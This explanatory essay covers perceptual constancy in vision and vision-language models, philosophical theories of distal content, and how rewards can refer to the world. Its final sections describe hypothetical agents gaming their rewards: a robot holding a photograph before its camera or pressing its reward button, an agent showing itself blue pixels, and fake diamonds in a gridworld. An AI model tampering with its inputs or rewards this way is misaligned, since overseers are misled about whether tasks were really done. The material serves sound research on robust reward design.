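A network's record of a hidden object also has to change when the object is removed. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on videos of real hands closing, with a coin added to the palm. When the hand reopened, the network predicted a coin in 75% of the cases where the coin was still there, and in every case where it had been removed before the hand closed. The network had apparently learned that a hand that once held a coin always holds one, which is another form of empty invariance.

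The researchers then trained the encoder as well and included examples of coins being taken away. On eight new videos, the network predicted a coin whenever there was one and never after it was taken away, although only three of the videos had a version with the coin removed. Its score on IntPhys fell to about 30%, well below chance.

The same mistake would matter for a robot rewarded for putting a cup in a drawer. If someone took the cup out in view of the robot's camera, a reward based on such a record would still count the task as done.

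## What do vision-language models report about color, size and shape?

Vision-language models correctly answer most questions about size and position in ordinary photographs. But when a picture gives a misleading impression of the scene, leading models of 2026 still often answer based on that impression. Their internal activity tends to contain more information about the scene than their answers do.

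Vision-language models have two main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, roughly one list for each small patch. A language model then processes these lists together with the words of the question and writes an answer. A wrong answer can come from either part or from how they work together.

### ConstancyBench

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConstancyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs, videos and classic figures. The first version covered 33 models, and an enlarged version by Sun, Wang and colleagues covers 155.

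In one of the color questions, a model sees the same bridge lit up at night and by day, and has to say whether the bridge itself has changed color. The correct answer is no. The size questions are about objects at different distances, and the shape questions are about objects, such as rotating tables, at different angles.

The 155 models averaged 72% on shape, 59% on color and 58% on size. Some individual results are below.

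| Model | Shape | Color | Size | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97% | 82% | 93% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 93% | 78% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80% | 86% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 87% | 76% | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 87% | 38% | 53% | 54% |

In the study's results table, o1 and the largest Qwen2.5-VL score higher than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers name as the best models. In the first version of the study, scores on color and size rose about equally steeply with the number of parameters, while scores on shape rose half as steeply, and that rise could have been due to chance. The three Qwen2.5-VL models show the same pattern, with gains of 40 points on color, 37 on size and 6 on shape.

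Overall scores ranged from 5% to 91%, but the lowest ones are hard to interpret. The model with 5% overall scored at least 27% on each kind of question, which is impossible if all the scores are based on the same answers. Missing answers probably count as wrong only in the overall score.

Descriptions of ConstancyBench give the number of questions as both 236 and 253. The scores in the table fit a total of 236, with 50 questions on color, 30 on shape and 156 on size. Because only 30 questions cover shape, one answer changes a model's shape score by more than 3 percentage points.

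### Could a model pass without constancy?

A model can answer many of these questions from common knowledge, without judging what the image shows. It can answer that a half-open door is a rectangle because doors usually are, and that the bridge has kept its color because people seldom repaint bridges. GPT-4o correctly attributed the bridge's different appearance at night to artificial light, but that is also common knowledge.

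Some of the color scores suggest that models also rely on a default answer. The paper prints three color questions about bridges and buildings in full, and the correct answer to all three is no. A model that always said no would get them all right whatever the images showed, which is again the empty kind of invariance. Qwen2-VL scored 90% on color with 2 billion parameters, but 70% with 7 billion and 76% with 72 billion. The 9-billion-parameter Ovis1.5-Gemma2 scored 94%, well above o1. These small models seem more likely to favor the answer that is usually right than to see surface color better than much larger models do. Photographs of a bridge before and after someone repainted it would help settle this.

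The comparison with people is weak too. Seven college students took part in the first version and did better than the models on all three constancies. But the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants got right, which helped ensure a high human score. The table for the enlarged set includes no human scores.

Sun, Yu and colleagues infer from the higher shape scores that models process shape differently from color and size. But the shape questions may just be easier. The researchers suspect that models can answer the rotating-table questions using stored impressions from different angles, without a single representation of the whole shape. They also compare the models to infants, who they say acquire shape constancy before size and color constancy. They cite no study for that order, and psychologists have reported size constancy in newborns.

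### When the picture and the scene disagree

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested newer models on scenes where knowledge of everyday objects doesn't help. The scenes contain cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones of random sizes on a gray floor. In one image, a cube is 132 pixels wide and a nearby gap between two other objects is 60 pixels wide. The cube looks too wide for the gap only because it is closer to the camera. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. When Dan gave them a map of the scene from above, all three answered that it would.

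The full test has true and false statements about five relations, such as which of two objects is taller and whether an object would fit through a gap. Dan balanced the statements so that a simple rule about the picture, such as comparing widths in pixels, would score exactly 50%. At low reasoning effort, the three models scored 76% to 86%. They were 18 to 37 points more accurate when the rule was right than when it was wrong. Excluding two relations that have other difficulties, such as hidden points of contact, the difference was 7 to 29 points.

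The models had the most trouble with gaps. When the pixel widths were misleading, GPT-5.5 was right on only 33% of the medium-difficulty statements about gaps, which is worse than chance. More reasoning raised this to 57%. But all three models were right 99% to 100% of the time when Dan replaced the picture with the objects' coordinates and gave an exact definition of each relation. The models can evidently reason about a layout once they have it, so most of their difficulty is in working out the layout from the picture.

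Only some of the misleading gaps test size constancy. In these, the object is farther away than the gap and looks narrow enough to pass through, but is too wide. A simple formula that scales each apparent width by distance gets 87% to 97% of these cases right. Opus 5.5 got 80% to 87% right, GPT-5.5 47% to 50%, and Gemini 33% to 63%. In the other misleading cases, the gap usually extends away from the camera and so looks narrower than it is. The formula fails there because the observer must also account for the angle.

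Dan also had the models draw each scene from above, and scored the drawings with a constancy index. Let m be the ratio of depth to width in the drawing, as a fraction of the true ratio. Let c be the same fraction for a map copied directly from positions in the picture. Then

constancy index = ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

A copy of the picture scores 0% and a correct map scores 100%. A camera looking across a floor squashes depth, so in the medium-difficulty scenes the picture typically kept 0.61 of the true ratio (c = 0.61). Opus 5.5's maps typically kept 0.83, which gives a score of ln(0.83/0.61) / ln(1/0.61), or about 62%. The median score over individual scenes was 60% for Opus 5.5, 7% for Gemini and −1% for GPT-5.5.

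Dan interprets older experiments as showing that people score about 50% when they judge the shape of things on the ground with one eye. Opus 5.5 scores close to that, but the older experiments used real scenes, and Dan did not test people on these pictures. On the misleading gap questions, whether a model's map was right had little connection with whether its answer was right.

The weakness is easy to miss in ordinary photographs because the picture and the scene rarely conflict. The three models correctly identified which of two objects was closer to the camera in 95% to 98% of 600 photographs. The farther object was lower in the picture in only 88 of the photographs, but these accounted for 60% to 82% of each model's errors.

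The nearest test of how recent models perceive surfaces concerns materials. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) compared people with 12 openly available models, using rendered objects that differed in material, including how rough and metallic they were. In one task, the observer saw a reference object and chose which of two others had the same material. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 80% of the time when the light differed from the reference, compared with 77% for people, and 74% of the time when the shape differed, compared with 83% for people.

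Giving the same answer every time would score about 50% on this task, so the model must have been able to tell the materials apart. But the result doesn't isolate color or show which cues the model used. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues did identify the cues used by a network trained on surface color.

### Do these models see illusions?

A model that reports the same illusions as people might be correcting for light and distance as they do, or it might be recognizing a famous illusion and repeating what people have written about it.

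Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, separated these possibilities with look-alikes of ten well-known illusions. For example, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are actually equal, but in Ullman's version one is visibly much longer. The three leading models in the experiment, versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. They also reported illusions in some of the plain pictures Ullman included as controls. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in nearly all the look-alikes.

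A model that reports an illusion in a picture without one is probably matching the picture to something in its training data. Its human-like answers to real illusions may come from the same kind of matching.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's failure comes from such recall. They divided the model's drop in accuracy on altered illusions by its drop on pictures with similar alterations but no illusion pattern. The ratio was 1.97 for GPT-5, so the familiar pattern roughly doubled the drop. For Claude Opus 4.1, the two drops were almost equal. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a ratio of 0.13, but it had scored 22% on the original illusions, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

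GPT-5 scored between 0% and 5% on the altered illusions, even when the alterations were so large that people would almost always notice them. Telling it to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 points, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-5 can see the alterations. But the same instruction lowered its score on the originals by 84 points. A model that merely switched its usual answer from "the same" to "different" would show both effects.

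These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on recall.

### Models can encode more than they report

A model may also encode useful visual information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) describes models that often failed to say whether two circles overlapped, but simple decoders could extract enough information for such tasks from the vision encoders of openly available models.

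*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on six visual tasks. Models often scored at chance although their encoders had the information needed for the task. Decoders attached to later layers did about as well as those attached to the encoder, so the information was not lost in between. The paper concluded that the language model fails to interpret the information it receives.

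Shape constancy requires an observer to know how a surface slants. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed models a folded surface covered in dots and asked for its angle. The dots change size and shape as the surface slants away. The models kept giving the same few answers, most commonly 0 or 45 degrees in either direction, whatever the true slant. Yet activity in the visual part of four models was strongly related to the true geometry. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on labeled examples reduced its average error from 48 degrees to 5, though its answers still clustered around certain numbers.

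One reason for the gap may be that models compare things by name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models match a shape in one picture to one of four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B made almost no mistakes with common shapes such as stars and circles, but matched random squiggles correctly 57% of the time. Directly comparing its internal activity for the squiggles gave the right match 86% of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score from 57% to 38%, apparently because it made up misleading descriptions.

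Teaching models invented names for the squiggles closed much of the gap, and training them on the matching task worked even better. If this explanation is right, a model should more reliably report that a cup is still the same color when that color has a common name, such as white.

Dan found a similar gap for layout in Qwen3-VL-4B. A decoder recovered the objects' depths from the model's activity with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. But the model was right about only 62% of the medium-difficulty statements, and the ratio of depth to width in its maps was a quarter of the true ratio.

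Comparisons of this kind favor the decoder. Dan trained it on the true positions and specified which patches belonged to each object, while the model had to find the objects itself and had no training on the task. A similar decoder given exact measurements of the picture instead of the model's activity reached 0.87, and a more flexible one reached 0.95. The model's activity therefore contains enough information to compute the layout, but the model may not have computed it.

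The information may also fail to reach the last position of the prompt, where the model's activity determines the first word of its answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) reports that decoders attached to this position did little or no better than the model's own answers on tasks that required matching points between real photographs. On the harder of two such tasks, decoders attached to the image patches did better. Zou and Marttinen found that decoders at the last position were generally near chance at identifying the closer of two rendered objects, even though the activity for the objects themselves gave the right order.

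The language model can also help with perception. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about which parts of an image belong together improves over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then drops steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features by limiting how much context they contained, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved accuracy without any training by highlighting the image regions that a model's deeper layers had already picked out. So the gap varies with the task and the model, and people can sometimes narrow it without more training.

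### Which of the two would a reward use?

A reward can depend only on information that reaches the final score. Suppose a robot earns a point each time a vision-language model answers yes when asked whether a box would now fit between two jars. A decoder might recover the real widths from the model's activity, but the reward depends only on the model's answer. If the model compares widths in the image rather than real widths, the robot could earn the point by moving the box farther from the camera until it looks narrow enough.

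Engineers can also build a reward that doesn't use the model's verbal answer. They might train a small network to score success from the model's internal activity, or compare the activity for the camera image with the activity for a description of the goal. Such a reward could use information missing from the model's answers, but it isn't guaranteed to. The small network learns whatever predicts success in its training examples. If the box in those examples always looked narrower than the gap when it really was narrower, the network could predict success as well from widths in the picture as from real widths.

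Training the whole model to judge robots might bring its reports closer to what it encodes, as training did for slant and squiggles. But this training could still fail in situations it didn't cover. Researchers therefore need to test whether a reward has size constancy by varying distance and real size separately and checking which one the score follows.

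## Does a constancy make a representation about the world?

Philosophers disagree about whether a constancy is enough to make an internal state about the world. If a rat's brain goes into the same state whether a snake is near or far, in sun or in shade, the state is probably not about any one pattern of light. But it might be about something those patterns have in common, rather than the snake. To rule this out, most theories appeal to something besides constancy, such as what the state is for or how the animal uses it.

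### The problem of distal content

Suppose a kangaroo rat sees a rattlesnake. The snake reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the rat's retina, and the pattern produces a state in the rat's brain. We want to say that this state is about the snake. But the light and the retinal pattern also helped cause it. The *problem of distal content* is to explain what makes the state about the snake rather than about one of these nearer causes.

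The simplest theory, that a state is about whatever reliably causes it, doesn't determine whether the state represents a snake, a snake-shaped pattern of light or a snake-shaped pattern on the retina, because all three reliably cause it. Measuring information doesn't single out the snake either. If the snake affects the brain only through the light, the brain state can't carry more information about the snake than about the light. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent theories based on information still assign content to the wrong link in the causal chain. Similarly, decoding a cup's color from a network's activity doesn't show that the activity represents the color rather than the pixels, because it carries at least as much information about the pixels.

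Many philosophers therefore add the idea of a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories on which a state's content depends partly on what selection or learning favored it for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favored earlier hearts that pumped it. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Likewise, a state can have the function of responding to snakes and still occur when the rat sees a stick, so these theories allow for error.

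A function can still leave the distance open. Certain cells in a toad's brain, the T5(2) cells, become active when a worm passes. As Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019), explains, the mechanism that activates them has the function of responding to worms, but it also has the function of responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. It does the one by doing the other. (Philosophers also dispute whether the cells represent the worm as a worm, as food or as a small moving strip, but that is a separate question.)

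The philosopher Karen Neander tried to use this relation to solve the problem. The toad's visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms, and not the other way round, so on Neander's view the cells represent the worm. The philosopher Peter Schulte objected with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. If toads evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium, responding to red was a means of responding to potassium. Neander's rule would seem to imply that the toad's visual state represents potassium, although Neander holds that such states represent only visible features.

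### Many routes to one state

Fred Dretske, who helped found the teleological approach, argued in 1986 that a simple detector has no determinate distal content. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field and so lead them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. We could say that the magnets wrongly indicated the direction of the sediment, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the local field. Dretske thought nothing about the bacteria settles which description is right, because they have only one way of detecting the sediment.

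The kangaroo rat is different if either the sight of a snake or the sound of its rattle is enough to produce the brain state. The state can't be about the visual pattern in particular, because it also occurs when the rat hears the rattle in the dark. For the same reason, it can't be about the sound in particular, but the snake is present in both cases.

One objection is that the state might be about the whole set of stimuli, so that its content is "this visual pattern or that sound". Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns to recognize snakes by smell as well, the list of stimuli grows while the snake stays the same, so no fixed list describes what the state is about over the rat's lifetime.

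This leaves open what the state is about at a single moment, when the list is finite. Garson answers that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits, not to a particular list, so no finite list gives the content even at one moment. But that description still mentions stimuli, and the argument also needs the claim that their connection to snakes unites them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem: the reply seems to deny determinate content to innate perceptual systems. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

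Ruth Millikan, another founder of the approach, looked at how an animal uses a state rather than at what causes it. A frog's visual state leads it to shoot out its tongue, which feeds the frog only if there is food in front of it. On this view, the state is about frog food, rather than light or a retinal image, because food has to be there for the frog's response to succeed in the usual way. This solution doesn't require a constancy.

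### Burge's thesis

Tyler Burge gave constancies a much larger role in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He distinguishes perception from sensory registration, in which an animal responds to what reaches its sensors without representing anything beyond them. Salmon, for example, find their way home by tracking the average concentration of chemicals in the water. Burge counts this only as registration, because averaging and filtering use signals already present in the stimulus. A constancy has to go beyond the stimulus, since many different scenes could have produced the same stimulus.

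Visual systems select among these possible scenes through regular patterns of processing that favor the likeliest causes. A system might treat gradual changes in brightness as changes in the light and sharp edges as changes in the surface. Burge thinks such principles only describe how the visual system works, and that the animal doesn't know or apply them. But they give the resulting state a condition for accuracy, which is that the surface or object is as the system took it to be.

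Adams and Maher write in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that Burge holds constancies to be "necessary as well as sufficient" for perceptual representation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge is more confident that they are sufficient and only conjectures that they are necessary.

Burge also separates accuracy from usefulness. An animal that often flees from harmless shadows may survive better than one that judges every shadow correctly, so an inaccurate perception can still be useful. Burge concludes that biological function alone can't explain what makes a perception accurate.

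The claim that constancies are necessary has some odd consequences. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, points out that smell and the sense of temperature involve few constancies, so Burge has to treat them as largely non-perceptual. Yet the sense of temperature can apparently misrepresent how hot an object is. Burge also denies representational content to some of the visual states that guide honeybees in fast flight, although biologists attribute content to them. Schwarz argues that Burge reaches these conclusions by stipulation and ignores successful probabilistic models of perception whose notion of content isn't tied to constancy.

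These examples are good reasons to doubt that a state needs a constancy to be about the world. They don't show that a constancy is insufficient, and whether it is sufficient is the more important question for a network that has one.

### Schulte's proposal and Garson's objections

In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte tried to combine Burge's insights with a theory based on function. In a 2018 paper, Schulte used constancies to solve the problem of distal content directly. A toad responds to an elongated object 1 centimeter high whether it is far away and fills 2 degrees of the visual field or close and fills 32 degrees. The object is present in all the normal cases, but no single type of retinal pattern is. Schulte infers that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object, not to any particular retinal pattern.

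On this proposal, a perceptual state has distal content only if it meets three conditions.

- **Constancy.** A constancy mechanism produced the state.
- **Naturalness.** The content is the most natural of the state's normal causes, which Schulte explains as the one that is least like an arbitrary list. This is meant to exclude "this retinal pattern or that one or that one".
- **Immediacy.** If several causes are equally natural, the content is the nearest of them. In the potassium example, the toad's state is about the red speck and not about potassium.

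Garson objects to each of the three. Schulte argues for constancy on the grounds that many different stimuli lead to one state, but Dretske had already made that argument. Dretske's version also covers a rat that detects snakes by both sight and sound, whereas constancies, as Garson understands them, belong to a single sense. Schulte has therefore narrowed Dretske's answer without giving a reason, like someone who claims that knowledge must be *justified* true belief but whose argument supports only "true belief".

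Garson considers the reply that Schulte was only trying to explain perception within a single sense. That would make the narrower condition less arbitrary, but Garson thinks a theory that covers both cases is better because it shows what they have in common.

The naturalness condition seems ad hoc to Garson, because Schulte adds it only to exclude unwanted lists. Dretske needed no such rule, since some animals do keep learning new signs. Garson finds the immediacy condition plausible but thinks it answers a different question. Redness and potassium are both properties of the insect, so we already know which object the state is about when we choose between them.

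Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms fail and also argued against the Dretskean alternative. Whether learning solves the problem of distal content remains in dispute. Schulte's approach has the clear advantage that it can account for distal content in an innate visual system. Garson's point about generality also has force, but it concerns the theory's scope. Even if Garson is right, a visual constancy can still support distal content, as one example of the many-to-one relation that Dretske described.

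### A pattern that stays in the light

A more serious objection is that some property of the stimulus may stay the same whenever the constancy works. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, gives an example with two surfaces that fill an observer's view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is gray and reflects half. The observer's visual system follows one rule, treating the surface that sends the most light as white.

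| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light from A | Light from B | Surface judged white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B, wrongly |

When the even light dims, A sends half as much light as before but still looks white, so the observer has color constancy. The amount of light from A differs between the two cases, but A's part of the image is the brightest in both. Being the brightest part of the image is a fact about the light reaching the eye, and it holds every time the observer correctly sees white. By Schulte's reasoning, then, the visual system has as much of a function to respond to the brightest part of the image as to white surfaces.

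Schulte could reply that whiteness is the more natural of the two, since "brightest" involves a comparison with the rest of the image. Balthazar answers that comparisons can be natural, as when one event is later than another. The physical basis of color often involves comparisons too. For example, an electron in a surface absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a higher one. Describing a surface by its reflectance avoids comparison, but very different physical structures can produce the same reflectance, which some philosophers think makes it an unnatural property.

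The objection applies directly to networks. A network that compares a cup with the table under it has constancy as long as the cup stays on that table, but the ratio between the two is in the pixels. More generally, most vision networks give the same output whenever they get the same image, so each output always goes with some property of the image, even if the only way to describe that property is "an image that produces this output".

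Balthazar's objection is therefore strongest against a system that relies on a single cue. If a network uses the table in one scene, the brightest patch in another and the shadows in a third, the images that lead to "white" may share no simple property, so the white surface is a better candidate for what they have in common. The large networks trained to name color chips seem closer to this case, because they kept their constancy when the patches on the wall were missing or wrong. This is a difference of degree, though, and the theories don't specify how complicated the pattern must be before the surface becomes the better candidate.

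Balthazar also raises a smaller problem about history. Suppose an animal's ancestors had a visual system capable of color constancy but always lived under the same illumination. Each surface would then always have reflected the same light to their eyes, so the constancy would never have been used, and selection would have favored responding to that light as much as to the surface. Schulte's argument therefore depends on whether a system actually coped with variation while it was acquiring its function, as well as on whether it could.

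### Is exercising a constancy enough?

Adams and Maher, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, argue that a constancy isn't enough for representation even if it picks out a distant object. They compare it with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped, and it can occur by mistake when the temperature is normal. Burge would count it as a mere sensory response. But it differs from a constancy mainly in indicating something inside the body rather than outside it. Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should turn an indicator into a representation.

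Burge answers that a constancy separates how things are from how they appear. Adams and Maher reply that the retinal image is a physical pattern, as real as the object, rather than an appearance in the relevant sense. Burge agrees that the image represents nothing. A system that responds to the object despite changes in the image has distinguished two real things, but it has not yet distinguished appearance from reality.

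They also argue that a genuine representation requires a system that can respond to its own errors. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window can't do anything about it, so the standard comes entirely from outside. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can apply the standard to himself. Constancy mechanisms are more like the window. They often correct for only part of a change in distance or light, and they can't notice or repair the error.

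Adams and Maher think a larger system could supply what is missing. Some evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish young monkeys for false alarm calls and reward them for correct ones. If so, the monkeys' visual states might be held to a standard of accuracy that the monkeys themselves enforce.

The demand for self-correction is open to doubt. Many illusions persist after people learn that they are illusions, and it still seems natural to call those experiences inaccurate. Adams and Maher could reply that the person can correct the mistake in judgment even if the visual system cannot. But then the dispute is partly about whether to assess the visual system or the whole person.

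Partial constancy raises a problem even for someone who rejects that demand. Schulte once wrote that frogs respond to the real size of objects and not to the size of the retinal image. Adams and Maher object that size constancy is imperfect, so the response depends on both. Schulte's argument works best for a state that doesn't change with the proximal stimulus at all, which is rare in both people and networks.

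### Cameras and plants

Morgan (2018) argues in *Mindless accuracy* that Burge's conditions apply to things without minds. Burge thinks constancies mark the beginnings of mind, in animals such as bees and spiders. But most digital cameras now have a form of color constancy, called white balance. Some white balance algorithms do the kind of processing Burge describes in animals. They separate surface color from light by assuming that the scene averages to gray.

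Burge could reply that a constancy gives rise to perception only in an organism with biological needs. Morgan finds this unconvincing, partly because Burge is open to extending the account to artificial systems. Biological needs also have a specific role in the theory, which is to explain why a visual system's built-in assumptions fit its surroundings. Engineers produced this fit in cameras, as natural selection did in animals.

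Still, Morgan doesn't conclude that a camera represents colors in its own right. Its states seem to have content only because people interpret its pictures, and attributing content to those states doesn't help explain what they do inside the camera. So if cameras have constancies, a constancy isn't enough to give a system content of its own. Morgan takes Burge's underlying view to be that a system has such content only if accuracy helps explain what it does.

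Plants seem to meet this condition. Their cells contain chemical clocks that keep a rhythm of about 24 hours and adjust it using several cues, including light and heat. *Lavatera* turns its leaves overnight to face the coming sunrise, and *Arabidopsis* releases a chemical defense at the time of day when insects usually attack. Biologists explain these abilities partly by how accurately the clock follows the day, and they test this explanation by altering the clock or the cycle of light.

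Burge might say that "accurate" here only means "useful to the plant". Morgan answers with an imaginary insect that evolves to attack a little later, when the plant's defense has run low. An accurate clock would then harm the plant but still be accurate. By contrast, it would make little sense to call the Somalian cavefish's internal clock accurate or inaccurate, because the clock no longer helps the fish deal with day and night. The fish has lived in darkness for about two million years, and its clock now has a period of roughly 47 hours, though it still regulates the fish's metabolism.

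Morgan argues against the idea that any state with accuracy conditions of its own must be mental. If the argument works, we could show that a network's state is about a surface without first showing that the network has a mind. But we couldn't infer perception or understanding from the fact that the state is about the world.

### Which conditions could a trained network meet?

Philosophers developed these theories mainly for organisms. Of the arguments discussed here, Morgan's about cameras comes closest to covering networks, so applying the other theories to networks involves some guesswork.

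The networks that Flachot and colleagues trained to name color chips meet the condition that many stimuli lead to one state. They also meet Balthazar's requirement about history, because the lighting varied during training.

Some networks also separate illumination from surface reflectance. Flachot and colleagues' later network, which judged shades of gray, was trained to estimate both. By Burge's standard, this seems to go beyond averaging or filtering, and Morgan would accept much simpler algorithms.

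Dretske's condition is harder for most networks to meet. A typical network's connections stop changing once training ends, so it can't learn new signs as the kangaroo rat does. The set of images that produce a given output is fixed, though it may be enormous. A network that keeps learning while in use could come closer to meeting the condition.

It is less clear whether a network's states have functions of the right kind. Natural selection didn't produce them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories in which functions can come from other sources, such as individual learning or, in Nicholas Shea's theory, design. Garson has argued that a process can count as selection if it keeps some variants and drops others, even if nothing reproduces. Training adjusts a network's connections to reduce errors, which resembles learning but doesn't obviously involve competing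 variants.

Even if training creates functions, we still need to know what they are. The chip-naming networks reduced their errors by naming the right chip, so responding to surfaces is a plausible candidate. They did this by responding to pixel patterns, as the toad responds to retinal patterns. But every chip in their training was part of a computer-generated scene, where the "surface" was a set of numbers in the rendering program. It would take a further argument to show that their function extends to real paint. V-JEPA had no labels to match, so it is even less obvious that training favored its states because they tracked objects.

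If a network state gets its function from the labels people supplied or from what the designers wanted, its content may be borrowed from people, like the content of a photograph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory meant to explain how content originates can't rely on functions that already depend on someone's intentions. The borrowing may not matter to an engineer who only wants a state that follows the cup.

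In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner questions whether theories of content should rely on history at all. Theories that look back to evolution or learning have trouble giving a state a definite content while leaving room for error, so Buckner proposes a forward-looking theory instead. If that approach succeeds, we could look beyond a network's training history to determine the content of its states.

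Whether a network meets the requirement of self-correction depends on what we count as the system. Once training ends, a network can't change itself when it misjudges a surface. The network and its training program together can, but the program usually relies on an error signal that people set up. Adams and Maher would probably regard that signal as a standard imposed from outside.

The last disputed condition is that a whole organism must use the representation. For Burge, perceptions belong to the animal, not just to its visual system, and guide activities such as eating, navigating and escaping danger. Morgan suggests that a distinctively mental representation may need to combine information from several senses in a single spatial framework, centered on the subject, that the subject uses to act. A network that only names color chips does none of this. A robot that uses its estimate of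 a cup's position to reach for the cup comes closer, because the reach succeeds only if the cup is there.

Xie and Alanwar's decoder could extract information about the boxed ball from V-JEPA 2's encoder, but the network's own predictor made little use of that information. On a theory like Millikan's, the decoder's success would not be enough to make the encoder's state about the ball. Another part of the system would have to rely on that state in a way that normally works only when the ball is in the box.

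## What would it take for a reward to refer to the world and not to the sensor?

For engineering purposes, a reward refers to the world if it goes up when the task gets done and stays the same when only the sensor's view of the task changes. A reward computed from the latest camera image can't meet that standard once the agent can control what the camera shows. A reward computed from the agent's whole history, or from its estimate of the world state, can meet it, but only under conditions that are hard to guarantee.

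### An apricot on a plate

Suppose we want a robot to put one apricot on a plate. A person watches the room through a camera and, whenever there seems to be an apricot on the plate, presses a button that gives the robot its reward. As long as the robot can only pick things up and put them down, it has to put an apricot on the plate to earn the reward. Once it can do more, it might earn the reward without delivering an apricot, by holding a photograph of one in front of the camera or pressing the button itself.

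AI safety researchers call a goal an *environmental goal* if it concerns something in the environment rather than the agent's inputs. Suppose a robot's goal concerns an apricot, but its reward is computed from a camera image. The link between the image and the apricot may hold in every early test and break later, when the robot becomes more capable. A second camera that watches for interference with the first helps only until the robot can interfere with both.

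Alex Turner argues in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* that even an ideally wise person with unlimited time could not score every image correctly, because different world states can produce the same image and no single score would be right for all of them. A black image could come from an empty room with the lights off or from a disaster in the dark. A picture of people dying could be real or faked.

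We can't tell what a reward will encourage unless we know what the agent can do. Turner gives the example of a reward for blue pixels. An agent that can only move around will look for blue objects, but an agent that can control its own camera image does better by showing itself solid blue forever. The argument doesn't apply if the agent can observe the whole world state, or if people grade sequences of observations instead of single images.

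### A formal model of input tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. In slightly simplified form,

O = O(S; Θ)

reward = R(O)

Here S is the world state, O is the observation, and Θ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation. In the apricot example, Θ includes where the camera points and whether anything is stuck to its lens. Some variation in Θ is harmless, as when a robot turns its head. Input tampering happens when the agent pushes Θ outside the range the designer intended. For example, a self-driving car would be tampering if it used a bug to make its GPS receiver report that it was at its destination, and then stopped driving.

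The definition refers to the features that matter for the task because a camera always shows whatever is in front of it. If the robot holds up a photograph, the camera correctly shows the photograph, but the image no longer depends on whether there is an apricot on the plate.

Input tampering differs from two other failures. In one, the agent rewrites the program that computes the reward but leaves the observations alone. In the other, the reward is badly specified. For example, if the reward counts any small orange fruit and the robot brings a tangerine, the robot has exploited a mistake in the reward without changing how the camera relates to the plate.

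Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. However capable it becomes, an agent that maximizes reward can gain by influencing Θ only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions through Θ to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has such a chain. The action changes Θ, which changes the observation, which changes the reward. The chain shows only that tampering might increase the reward.

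### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid containing a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area, but it sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area.

Two other squares on the grid let the agent tamper with its view. Each time it steps on the first, a fake diamond appears in one of the four squares it can see. The second adds fake rocks. The fakes work like pictures taped to a camera lens, so they stay in view wherever the agent goes. If it tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

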